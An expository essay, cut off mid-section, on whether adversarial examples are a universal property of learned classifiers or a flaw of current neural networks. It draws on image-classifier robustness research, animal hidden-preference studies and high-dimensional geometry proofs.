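# Is adversarial misclassification a property of all learned classifiers or a flaw of current neural networks?

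## What counts as adversarial misclassification, and what "universal" could mean

Adversarial misclassification is the failure of a classifier on an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make it fail. A classifier is any system that assigns inputs to categories, such as a program that labels photographs, an immune cell that reacts to some molecules and ignores others, or a monkey that presses one button for faces and another for houses. Most of the research concerns artificial neural networks, programs that learn to label images by adjusting millions of numerical settings until their answers fit a large set of labelled examples. These networks label ordinary photographs very accurately but go wrong on altered copies that people can't tell from the originals. Researchers disagree about whether any system that learns from examples must have this weakness or whether it comes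 from the way engineers currently build and train networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the argument in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took several trained networks and searched for the smallest change to each image that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The search succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified every altered photograph in the sample they printed as an ostrich.

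Random noise did far less harm than adversarial perturbations even when it was much larger, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.063 made one network misclassify every image. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

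### Images as points, and the search for a perturbation

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A 32×32 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a 224×224 photograph has 150,528. Each image is therefore a single point in a space with that many dimensions, and an altered copy is another point nearby. A classifier divides this space into regions, each assigned to a category, and the decision boundary is the surface where its output changes from one category to another. A perturbation changes the output by moving the image across this boundary.

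The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. L2 size is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank changes in opposite orders. In a 32×32 color image with values between 0 and 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 and an L-infinity size of 0.031, while switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures. The single-value change is therefore smaller by L2 but about thirty times larger by L-infinity. Some researchers count the changed pixels instead. None of these measures closely matches human visual perception.

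Random trial and error seldom finds a perturbation that works, so attackers use the gradient. Engineers train a network by adjusting it to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each colour value increases slightly. An attacker leaves the network unchanged and uses this gradient to adjust the image so that the loss rises.

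Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed an adversarial perturbation in one step. They moved every colour value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raised the loss. The perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's settings and J the loss. Each change is imperceptible, but thousands of them raise the loss together. With ε = 0.007, the perturbation changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

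A stronger method takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it goes outside the allowed distance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started such searches from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

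The same search can also serve as a training method. In adversarial training, engineers run it at every step, show the network the perturbed copies that currently cause the most trouble, keep the correct labels, and adjust the settings to fit. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two levels,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and δ any perturbation of the permitted size: find the settings for which even the worst perturbation does little damage. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one digit network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten categories, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

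That last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under perturbations of a stated size. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the images still classified correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the result is an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Its benchmark uses an L-infinity size of 8/255 or an L2 size of 0.5 for 32×32 images, and an L-infinity size of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It runs AutoAttack, which applies four attacks in turn. For standard networks, trained only on ordinary images, the result has barely changed since 2013. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all networks without special robustness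 training to below 10%.

### Two definitions that usually agree

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer on input x, and c(x) is the reference label, which researchers take as correct. For images, the reference label is usually what people say the image shows. Researchers use two tests for whether x has an adversarial perturbation within distance ε.

- Answer change: some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x).
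- Error region: some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The error region is the set of all points where the classifier's answer differs from the reference label.

The answer-change test and the error-region test can give opposite results on a single handwritten digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a 3 to make a figure that people read as a 5. Suppose that ε allows 20 changed pixels. A classifier that labels both images "3" passes the answer-change test on this pair, but it fails the error-region test because it has mislabelled a 5. A classifier that labels every possible image as people do has no error region, but it counts as vulnerable under the answer-change test because it labels the first image "3" and the second "5".

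The gap can be very wide. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated it for random strings of on/off values, where a string belongs to the category if certain values are all on. Suppose the true rule requires two particular values to be on, but the learned rule requires a hundred, including those two. In a random string, about fifty of the hundred are off, so with their formulas an attacker needs about fifty flips to change the learned answer from "no" to "yes", which makes the classifier look very robust. But the attacker almost never needs more than two flips to turn on the two values in the true rule, and then the learned answer is still "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

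The two tests agree when the classifier was right about the original and no change within ε alters the reference label. Under the same conditions, they also agree with a third definition, which compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with the reference label of the original. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that these conditions nearly hold in practice when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. That seems right for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues needed an L2 change of 19 to replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, whereas Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found an image that a network misclassified at a distance of 0.189 from a photograph.

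The agreement no longer holds for handwritten digits with larger allowed changes. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change up to an L-infinity size of 0.4 could alter its answer. They then redrew digits by hand within that limit until people read a different number. The network agreed with the people on 12% of these images, about the same as guessing. The guarantee was sound, but it was the wrong one to want, because it kept the network's answer the same even when the correct answer had changed.

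The definition also determines what a proof can establish. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, call an image vulnerable if a point within ε receives a label other than the original image's category. Their theorem covers even a classifier that never errs, since such a classifier also has boundaries, whereas proofs that use the error region don't apply to a perfect classifier. A proof that the classifier's label must change nearby therefore establishes that errors must lie nearby only if it also shows that the reference label stays the same over that distance.

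### Perturbed images, fooling images, noise and illusions

The well-known panda image that a classifier labels a gibbon is a perturbed image. It starts as an ordinary picture that the classifier gets right, and a search then changes it very slightly. Three other kinds of failure often come up in the same discussions, and they are evidence for different things.

Fooling images are not made from ordinary pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by simulated evolution, keeping whichever mutants raised a network's confidence in some category. This produced patches of static that a photograph classifier labelled as a lion with more than 99% confidence. A person sees nothing in such an image, so there is no correct original from which to measure ε. The proper answer would be "none of these", which a network with 1,000 fixed categories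 cannot give. The network's high confidence makes the result striking. High-confidence static was hard to find, though. After 20,000 generations, the method had passed 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 categories, and the median confidence was about 22%. Smoother, more regular patterns reached a median of 88%.

Random noise can cause errors without any search. Ford and colleagues repeatedly added random noise to a CIFAR-10 picture, and the classifier labeled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". These copies were at a distance of about 2.22 from the original. A deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.159, about fourteen times closer.

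Visual illusions are errors of human perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point inward on one and outward on the other. Unlike a typical adversarial example, the figure causes an error about length rather than category, has plainly visible arrowheads, and wasn't made by slightly altering a photograph. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, remark that human illusions generally don't resemble small perturbations of natural images. They count the label people give to the unaltered image as correct, because a person could never be wrong if the correct label were whatever that person said.

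### Four things "universal" could mean

Somebody who calls adversarial misclassification a universal property of learned classifiers may be making any of these claims:

- Existence: every learned classifier misclassifies some inputs.
- Extent: the misclassified inputs fill large regions of the space of possible inputs.
- Proximity: an error lies within a small perturbation of almost every correctly classified input.
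- Shared error: different kinds of classifier, people included, fail on the same inputs.

One does not imply the next, as a toy case shows. The possible inputs are the points of a square with sides one unit long. The reference label is "cat" in the left half and "dog" in the right half. Ordinary inputs, the ones that occur in life and in training, fill two small patches in the bottom fifth of the square, one in each half and both well away from the line between the halves.

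Suppose a learner puts its boundary at 0.501 instead of 0.5. It makes errors, but only in a thin strip that covers a thousandth of the square.

Another learner puts the boundary between the two patches in the right place but labels the whole upper half "dog", because no training example came from there. It misclassifies a quarter of all possible inputs, which satisfies the extent claim. But every ordinary input is at least 0.3 away from the nearest error, so a small perturbation can't reach one.

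Finally, suppose a learner is right everywhere except on horizontal stripes 0.0001 wide and 0.02 apart. Every input lies within about 0.01 of an error, so proximity holds. If a second learner has the same stripes shifted up by 0.01, proximity holds for both learners, but no input fools both. Each learner's stripes also cover only half a percent of the square, so proximity can hold without extent as well.

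Szegedy and colleagues guessed that real networks resemble the striped learner. They suggested that the errors are extremely improbable and yet dense, like the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but occur in every stretch of it. Ford and colleagues showed that nothing so exotic is necessary when the space has thousands of dimensions, because a perfectly flat boundary will do. If a share μ of noisy copies falls on the wrong side of a flat boundary, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each value, then the nearest error lies at distance

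d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is 0.23. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, but it does determine how far the noise itself carries an image, which is about σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. In three dimensions that is 0.17. In 3,072 it is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error. When Ford and colleagues measured actual networks, most images lay close to where a flat boundary would put them. A one-in-a-hundred error rate under heavy noise and an error almost on top of the original image are, on this account, the same fact seen from two distances.

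The shared-error claim comes in degrees. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit networks on separate halves of the training data and tested each on perturbed images made for the other. At their original size, the perturbations fooled the other network on 5.9% of images, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarged by roughly half, they fooled it on 43%, against 2.7% for noise. So networks of the same family share many errors, but far from all. Extending the claim to people is a much larger step. Elsayed and colleagues report that perturbed images shift the answers of people who see them for less than a tenth of a second, but the perturbations were large enough to notice. The title of a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, omits these qualifications.

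Those who think every learner has this weakness claim existence and extent for brains as well as networks. They argue that experience tests only a tiny part of what a learner could encounter. That argument alone does not establish proximity. Some defenders derive proximity from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. Some also claim shared error, which needs separate evidence.

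Those who blame current networks accept that every learner misclassifies some inputs, and they often argue that networks' errors are extensive. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the worry that a network trained to recognize birds has really learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace". These critics deny that anything that learns must misclassify inputs close to ones it gets right, and that people fail on the same inputs as networks. Mądry and colleagues considered the suggestion that adversarial attacks might be an inherent weakness of deep learning, but concluded from their training results that "secure neural networks are within reach".

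Whether a classifier counts as flawed can depend on the definition. In a forum discussion called *deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples*, one participant argues that a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, has no flaw if the only way to fool it is to alter an input until the input really looks like a member of another category. Such a forest has made no mistake under the error-region test, but under the answer-change test it is as vulnerable as any network whose answer flips at the same distance.

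## The argument from inputs that training never tested

Those who think that every learner misclassifies large regions of its possible inputs start by counting. With 256 levels for each of 3,072 values, there are 256^3072 possible 32×32 colour images, or about 10^7398. ImageNet has over a million photographs, and a person who took in three new views a second through eighty years of waking life would collect about five billion. Next to 10^7398, both numbers are as good as zero. The argument then goes like this:

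1. The possible inputs vastly outnumber the inputs that a learner meets.
2. Training, or natural selection, rewards and punishes only the answers to inputs that the learner meets, so it constrains answers only on those inputs and others close to them.
3. Many different mechanisms give the same answers there and different answers elsewhere.
4. So nothing has selected the learner's answers to the remaining inputs for being correct.
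5. So many of those answers will be wrong.

These premises are not specific to computers, so if they hold for neural networks, they also hold for brains. The conclusion is the extent claim, not the proximity claim.

A million training photographs would cover about one part in 10^3612 of the whole space of images, even if each one fixed the answer for every image that differs from it by at most 8/255 in each value. That range allows up to 17 levels per value, or about 10^3780 images around each photograph and 10^3786 around all million.

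A very simple learner illustrates the premise about many mechanisms. Suppose it computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. Then w₂ has no effect on any training answer, so every value of w₂ fits the data equally well. Gradient training changes w₂ in proportion to x₂, so it leaves w₂ at its starting value. Two learners that start with w₂ = 5 and w₂ = −5 can therefore agree on every training example but give opposite answers when x₂ is 1.

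The step from "unselected" to "often wrong" is weaker. Nearly all of the 10^7398 images are static, and the right answer for static is "none of these". A learner that gave this answer to anything unfamiliar would be right on almost all of the images without ever being tested on them. So we can't infer how many answers are wrong from the number of untested inputs. That depends on the learner's default answer to unfamiliar inputs.

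### Simulated birds and real frogs

Biologists made a version of this argument twenty years before Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations. In 1993 the zoologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist published two papers that used small simulated networks to explain why females of many species favour extravagant males. They argued that a mechanism that evolved to recognise one signal will also respond to signals it has not been exposed to, in ways that selection did not shape. These responses are called hidden preferences. If a male happens to develop a trait that fits a hidden preference, he gains mates, and the trait spreads.

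In Enquist and Arak's *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), a neural network represented a female bird's visual system. Its input represented a male with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of its output represented her response. According to the magazine report *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (Down To Earth, 1993), Enquist and Arak trained the network with a procedure that imitates natural selection, until it responded strongly to long tails and weakly to short ones. *Neural network for female mate preference, trained by a genetic algorithm* (Kamo, 1998) describes the task as telling males of the right species from males of the wrong one, and notes that the trained networks responded to "supernormal stimuli", which are exaggerated versions of a signal that draw a stronger response than the normal signal does. Enquist and Arak concluded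 that recognition mechanisms have "inevitable biases in response", and that these might be enough to explain exaggerated male traits.

Animals do something similar after ordinary learning. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* gives the example of a rat that has learned to prefer a certain rectangle and then responds even more to a longer, thinner one. Psychologists call this peak shift. To see how it can arise, suppose an animal learns that a tail of length 10 is right and a tail of length 8 is wrong, and that each lesson spreads to similar lengths along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the curve around 8 from the curve around 10 gives a response of 0.39 at length 10, but the peak is 0.56, at a length of about 11.1, which the animal has never seen. By length 16 the response has fallen almost to nothing.

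Dawkins and Guilford objected in 1995 that very simple networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and so can't reveal general principles of perception. They argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals might not closely parallel peak shift. The calculation above suggests one way the two could differ. A network that multiplies tail length by a positive weight never responds less to a longer tail, whereas the animal's response rises a little beyond its experience and then collapses. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, name these patterns separately and call a response that doesn't decline over the range of interest "open-ended". The difference matters a good deal for the extent claim, because a classifier with an open-ended response accepts a huge range of unfamiliar inputs, while one with a peaked response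 accepts only a narrow band next to the familiar ones.

Dawkins and Guilford also suspected that another result, a preference for symmetrical patterns, was an artefact of the modellers' setup. In *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, Bullock and Cliff rebuilt Enquist and Arak's 1994 model, which had produced this result. Its artificial retina was a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor. The 147 receptors fed 15 simulated neurons, which drove a single yes-or-no neuron. The network's score was its rate of "yes" to a coloured five-by-five pattern minus its average rate of "yes" to three distractors, one white, one black and one random. Each pattern appeared in nine positions and four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Networks and patterns evolved alternately, and the patterns became symmetrical, as Enquist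 and Arak had reported.

Bullock and Cliff then changed only the number of orientations in which they showed the patterns, from four to sixteen, since real objects don't turn in steps of 90 degrees. Over twenty runs the evolved patterns became much more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. Even patterns that started with perfect two-sided symmetry, like a butterfly's wings, lost that structure. So the supposedly universal preference for complex symmetry came from using only four orientations. The networks still had hidden preferences, but a detail of their training determined which ones.

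Real frogs give a better test than simulated birds. The male túngara frog of Central America calls with a falling whine and can add a short "chuck". Researchers play calls from loudspeakers at either end of a dark chamber and note which loudspeaker the female approaches. Phelps and Ryan evolved simple networks to respond to the frog's actual call and used them to predict the biases of real females (*Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs*, 1998).

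Phelps and Ryan's next experiment, reported in *History influences signal recognition* (2000), bears directly on the premise about many mechanisms. They gave networks different evolutionary histories before selecting them all to recognise the túngara call. The networks learned the call equally well but responded differently to novel sounds, as the argument predicts. But the differences weren't arbitrary, because the closer a network's history came to the one biologists have reconstructed for the frog, the better the network predicted what real females did.

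Phelps, Ryan and Rand followed this up in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*. Their networks developed a bias towards calls resembling those of known ancestors, and when they tested female frogs, they found a strong bias towards a call like the one they had reconstructed for a recent ancestor. Selection had not acted on living females' response to that call, but it had probably favoured the response in their ancestors, so some responses that look untested are left over from earlier selection.

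The frogs' best-known hidden preference is more doubtful. Females of a related species, whose males never chuck, preferred their own males' calls with three chucks added by experimenters. Biologists inferred that the preference was older than the chuck. In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) tested females of three chuckless species, with at least 19 trials per experiment, and combined the results with earlier ones. He found the preference in only about a quarter of the cases, and in his reconstruction of the family tree, the chuck and the preference arose together several times. He found no support for the view that males had exploited an older bias.

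Biologists haven't dropped the general idea. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that a bias in the receiver may be the right default explanation for ornaments, and Welsh et al. (2025) list preferences for signals that don't yet exist as one of the two general routes by which new signals arise. But an exaggerated tail or a chuck added to a call is a large change that anyone can see or hear. The limited animal evidence supports a modest version of the extent claim and has no bearing on the proximity claim.

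### Untested answers are not free

Every learner has a starting point that settles the answers the data leave open. In the small learner with w₁ and w₂, training never tested the answer at x₂ = 1, but the starting value of w₂ completely determines it. If w₂ had started at zero, the learner would ignore x₂, which is sensible because x₂ has never carried any information.

The same thing happened in Bullock and Cliff's simulations. When they began with a pattern in one solid bold colour, such as green, the pattern sometimes evolved into solid blue. The networks' random starting weights already favoured one colour over another.

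Animals have built-in preferences as well. Young chicks imprint on the first conspicuous object they see and follow it. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* reports that chicks which had imprinted on one shade of red preferred a red they had never seen. If chicks spread the learned response evenly to similar colours, they would prefer the familiar shade. Chicks that had not imprinted found the first red and orange equally attractive, so the researchers attributed the result to colour biases that the chicks had from the start.

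In crickets, biologists can trace such a bias to the wiring. According to *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition*, neurons in the song-recognition circuit damp their response to long tones, probably because this saves energy or keeps recognition steady when the song gets louder or softer. As a side effect, the circuit favours songs with short pulses and long gaps. Katydids, relatives of crickets, seem to lack this bias, either because they damp less or because their circuit has a different design.

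These cases support both sides. The cricket's bias is a by-product, and nothing guarantees that it gives correct answers to songs no cricket has yet sung. A defender of the argument can say that any built-in preference can be right only by luck on inputs that selection never tested. I don't think "luck" is the right word for every such preference, because selection can favour a rule for its usefulness on ordinary inputs, and the rule then applies to untested inputs too.

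A brain that identifies a dog only when several cues agree makes fewer mistakes in fog and undergrowth, and for the same reason it will reject nearly all static. Whether a learner's answers on inputs that training never tested are mostly wrong therefore depends on how the learner is built, and we can find out only by measuring.

### How Salvatore and colleagues measured what a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured the variety of images that a network confidently assigns to a category such as "cat". They define the network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of all images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 90%.

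To collect members of the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of random values between 0 and 1. They use the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" to change the image in the direction that raises that probability, then clip its values to the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this until the probability passes 90%, then start again from fresh noise, up to a million times. This works far more reliably than the simulated evolution of Nguyen and colleagues, although Salvatore and colleagues used a lower probability threshold and left out networks whose gradients are hard to use. Across 18 networks with ten categories each, they failed to complete the search for only two of the 180 combinations of network and category.

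They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the collected images spread, in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the variance of the images along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 3,072 when all 3,072 directions have equal variance. If one direction has variance 10 and two others have variance 1 each, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because a single direction has most of the variance.

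The other measure uses the ratio of each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour in the collection to its distance to the nearest. In a space of d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases on a line, but in only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Ratios very close to 1 indicate many dimensions. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for large sets, and the estimates were still rising at a million images.

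| Images | Values per image | Accepted images: participation ratio | Accepted images: neighbour estimate | Natural images of a category: participation ratio | Natural images of a category: neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 | about 24 |
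| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |

CLIP learned to match pictures with written descriptions, so it has no fixed list of categories and instead scores how well an image fits a text. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted if it scored at least 0.6. This strict threshold was meant to guarantee confidence, but it also excluded typical photographs of cats, which score only about 0.3 against a plain description of a cat. Noise scores about 0.25. They also tried a string of meaningless letters as the description. The accepted images all looked like noise, but they spread over just as many dimensions as those accepted for "a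 photo of a bedroom", so the number of dimensions in CLIP doesn't measure how broad a concept is.

Salvatore and colleagues write that a set with 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072 "fills up nearly all of image space", which can't be true of volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two categories at once, so the ten accepted sets don't overlap, and on average each covers at most a tenth of the space. Similarly, the error stripes of the striped learner described earlier cover half a percent of the square, but points drawn from them spread out fully in both directions and give a participation ratio of 2.

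The participation ratio also depends on where the searches start. A million images of plain noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. If the search only has to move each noise image slightly before the network accepts it, the resulting collection will have nearly the same ratio. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that noise images nearly always have an accepted image close by. It doesn't measure the share of noise images that the network accepts unchanged, which is what the extent claim is about.

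### From many dimensions to short distances

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the many dimensions explain adversarial perturbations: the more directions the "cat" set extends in, the closer it comes to any given picture of a dog. They work this out for a toy case. Replace the accepted set with a solid ellipsoid that has d dimensions, in a space with D, and pick its centre and a test image at random. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

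(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

The formula has one part for the directions in which the ellipsoid extends and another for those in which it doesn't. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so each of these adds the full 1/6 to the squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid. In the other d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

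With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. At full dimension the first term vanishes. Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R = 19.3. Since √512 is 22.6, the formula gives 3.3², or about 11, but they report about 50. The results differ because their derivation simplifies the ellipsoid to a sphere of radius R. An ellipsoid is thin in some directions, and a random image usually lies outside it in those directions. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these axes gives about 52, so their figure of 50 is right and the formula underestimates the distance.

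Neither number is small enough to explain adversarial perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is a length of 7.1, while perturbations in the standard benchmark can be at most 1.74 long. Even if the second term were zero, the set would need at least 3,054 of the 3,072 dimensions to come within 1.74 of a random image. In the toy case, distance falls as the set's dimension rises, but real networks have errors much closer than the toy case predicts.

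The test by Salvatore and colleagues on 18 real CIFAR-10 networks is more persuasive. The networks had robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and the more robust ones accepted images spread over fewer dimensions. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600. Starting from real photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking of networks. A smaller set of measurements on ImageNet showed the same trends.

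The relationship is loose, however. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% accepted "frog" images spread over 3,016 dimensions, almost as many as for a network with no robustness. For a set of 250 dimensions, a random image is at least 21.7 away by the toy formula, yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still gets 29% of test images wrong under perturbations no longer than 1.74. An attacker doesn't need to reach 90% confidence in a new category, and a photograph near a boundary is not a random point. Adversarial training may also lower the dimension and raise the robustness without one causing the other.

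In the most robust networks, a few of the accepted images became recognisable. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, the search started from noise and produced images of horses, dogs and deer. Those categories spread over only 80 to 140 dimensions in that network. For most other categories, the search still produced noise. The main directions in which the accepted images varied also matched those of real photographs little better than chance.

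This result is evidence against the argument from untested inputs. Adversarial training shows a network only images close to its training photographs, in this case within a distance of 1.74. A noise image is on average at least 16 away from any photograph. Yet when the search starts from noise, networks that had this training accept far fewer kinds of image than networks without it. Training evidently constrains answers well beyond the inputs it tests, so the premise that it does so only nearby is false for these networks, or at least "nearby" must cover much more than the counting suggested. Salvatore and colleagues think better training can reduce the dimension, and don't regard it as a fixed consequence of having many pixels.

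### Why the comparison with people is uneven

The 3,060 dimensions for a network and the 10 to 20 for people describe different things, although the contrast looks overwhelming. Salvatore and colleagues got the first number by searching for any image the network would accept. They got the second by measuring photographs, without searching for what people would accept, so it describes what cameras record when someone points them at cats or trucks.

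If they had treated the network the same way, it would have looked much like a person. A standard CIFAR-10 network correctly labels about 95% of test photographs, often with at least 95% confidence. The photographs of cats that it accepts are nearly the same ones that people accept, so they must spread over about the same 10 to 20 dimensions.

People recognise cats not only in photographs but also in line drawings, cartoons, negatives and images with a fair amount of static. Moving each of the 3,072 values in one photograph of a cat up or down by one step, or leaving it unchanged, gives about 10^1466 images, and a person would see the same cat in all of them. The set of images that people accept as cats therefore extends in all 3,072 directions around each photograph, just as the network's does.

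How many dimensions this adds depends on the measure. With a thousand slightly noisy copies of each photograph, every image's nearest neighbours would be other copies of the same photograph, and the neighbour estimate would rise into the hundreds. The participation ratio would hardly change, and even with noise as strong as the natural variation between the photographs, it would rise only from 10 to about 40. So people's accepted set may well be much narrower than a standard network's, but the figure of 10 to 20 doesn't measure how narrow it is.

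The comparison shows that standard networks confidently assign classes to enormous numbers of images that mean nothing to people, and that such an image lies close to almost any starting image. It doesn't show whether people have their own large regions of confident error. Nobody can run the same search on a person, starting from a screen of static, because it requires computing the gradient of the person's answer. People also supply the reference labels, which makes their own errors harder to identify.

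The frog experiments avoid that last difficulty, because a loudspeaker is never a mate, whatever the female does. But the experimenters played modified versions of real calls, a few at a time. A female who approaches a whine with an unfamiliar chuck on the end has made an error on an untested input, which doesn't show that she would also approach noise.

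## Proofs that small perturbations must succeed, and whether natural images meet their conditions

The argument from untested inputs doesn't show that errors lie close to ordinary photographs, since they could be far away, among images that look like static. Several researchers have tried to prove that errors must be close by using geometry alone, without assuming anything about how the classifier works or how it learned. Such a proof would apply to brains as much as to networks. The proofs work for inputs that are spread evenly in a great many directions, but they guarantee very little for photographs, which aren't spread that way.

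### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The proofs rest on concentration of measure, which means that almost every point is close to any sizeable set. A sphere is the easiest example. In three dimensions, a random point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 is equally likely to have any height from −1 to 1, so about 9% of the surface is within 0.088 of the equator's height. In n dimensions, when n is large, the height roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.045, so about 95% of the surface is within 0.088 of the equator's height. This is true of any equator, because a sphere is the same in every direction.

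If the southern half of the sphere is red, the red half and everything within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface in three dimensions and nearly 99% in 500 dimensions.

The shape of the red set hardly matters. Among all sets that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap keeps most of the sphere farthest away. Scattering pieces of the cap only brings red closer to everything else. A distance calculated for a cap is therefore an upper limit for every set of the same size.

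Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

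d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 4.75 and √n is 22.4, so d is about 0.21. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The nearest error is closer than the outer sphere, which is 0.3 away, and it lies on the inner sphere itself, so the correct answer hasn't changed on the way there.

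The limit rises very slowly as accuracy improves. At an error rate of 1%, it is 0.10. For the classifier that errs once in a million inputs, cutting the error rate tenfold raises the limit by only 0.02.

### What trained networks did on the two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. To look for errors, they started at a random point and used the gradient to raise the loss, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18. At an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance could have been as large as 0.23, so the errors were somewhat closer than the geometry required.

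They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to measure its error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters did no better or worse on this measure than a very simple one. On this task, then, a network's design did not explain why errors were nearby, at least once it made any errors.

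But one design had none. This simple network computes a weighted sum of squares,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

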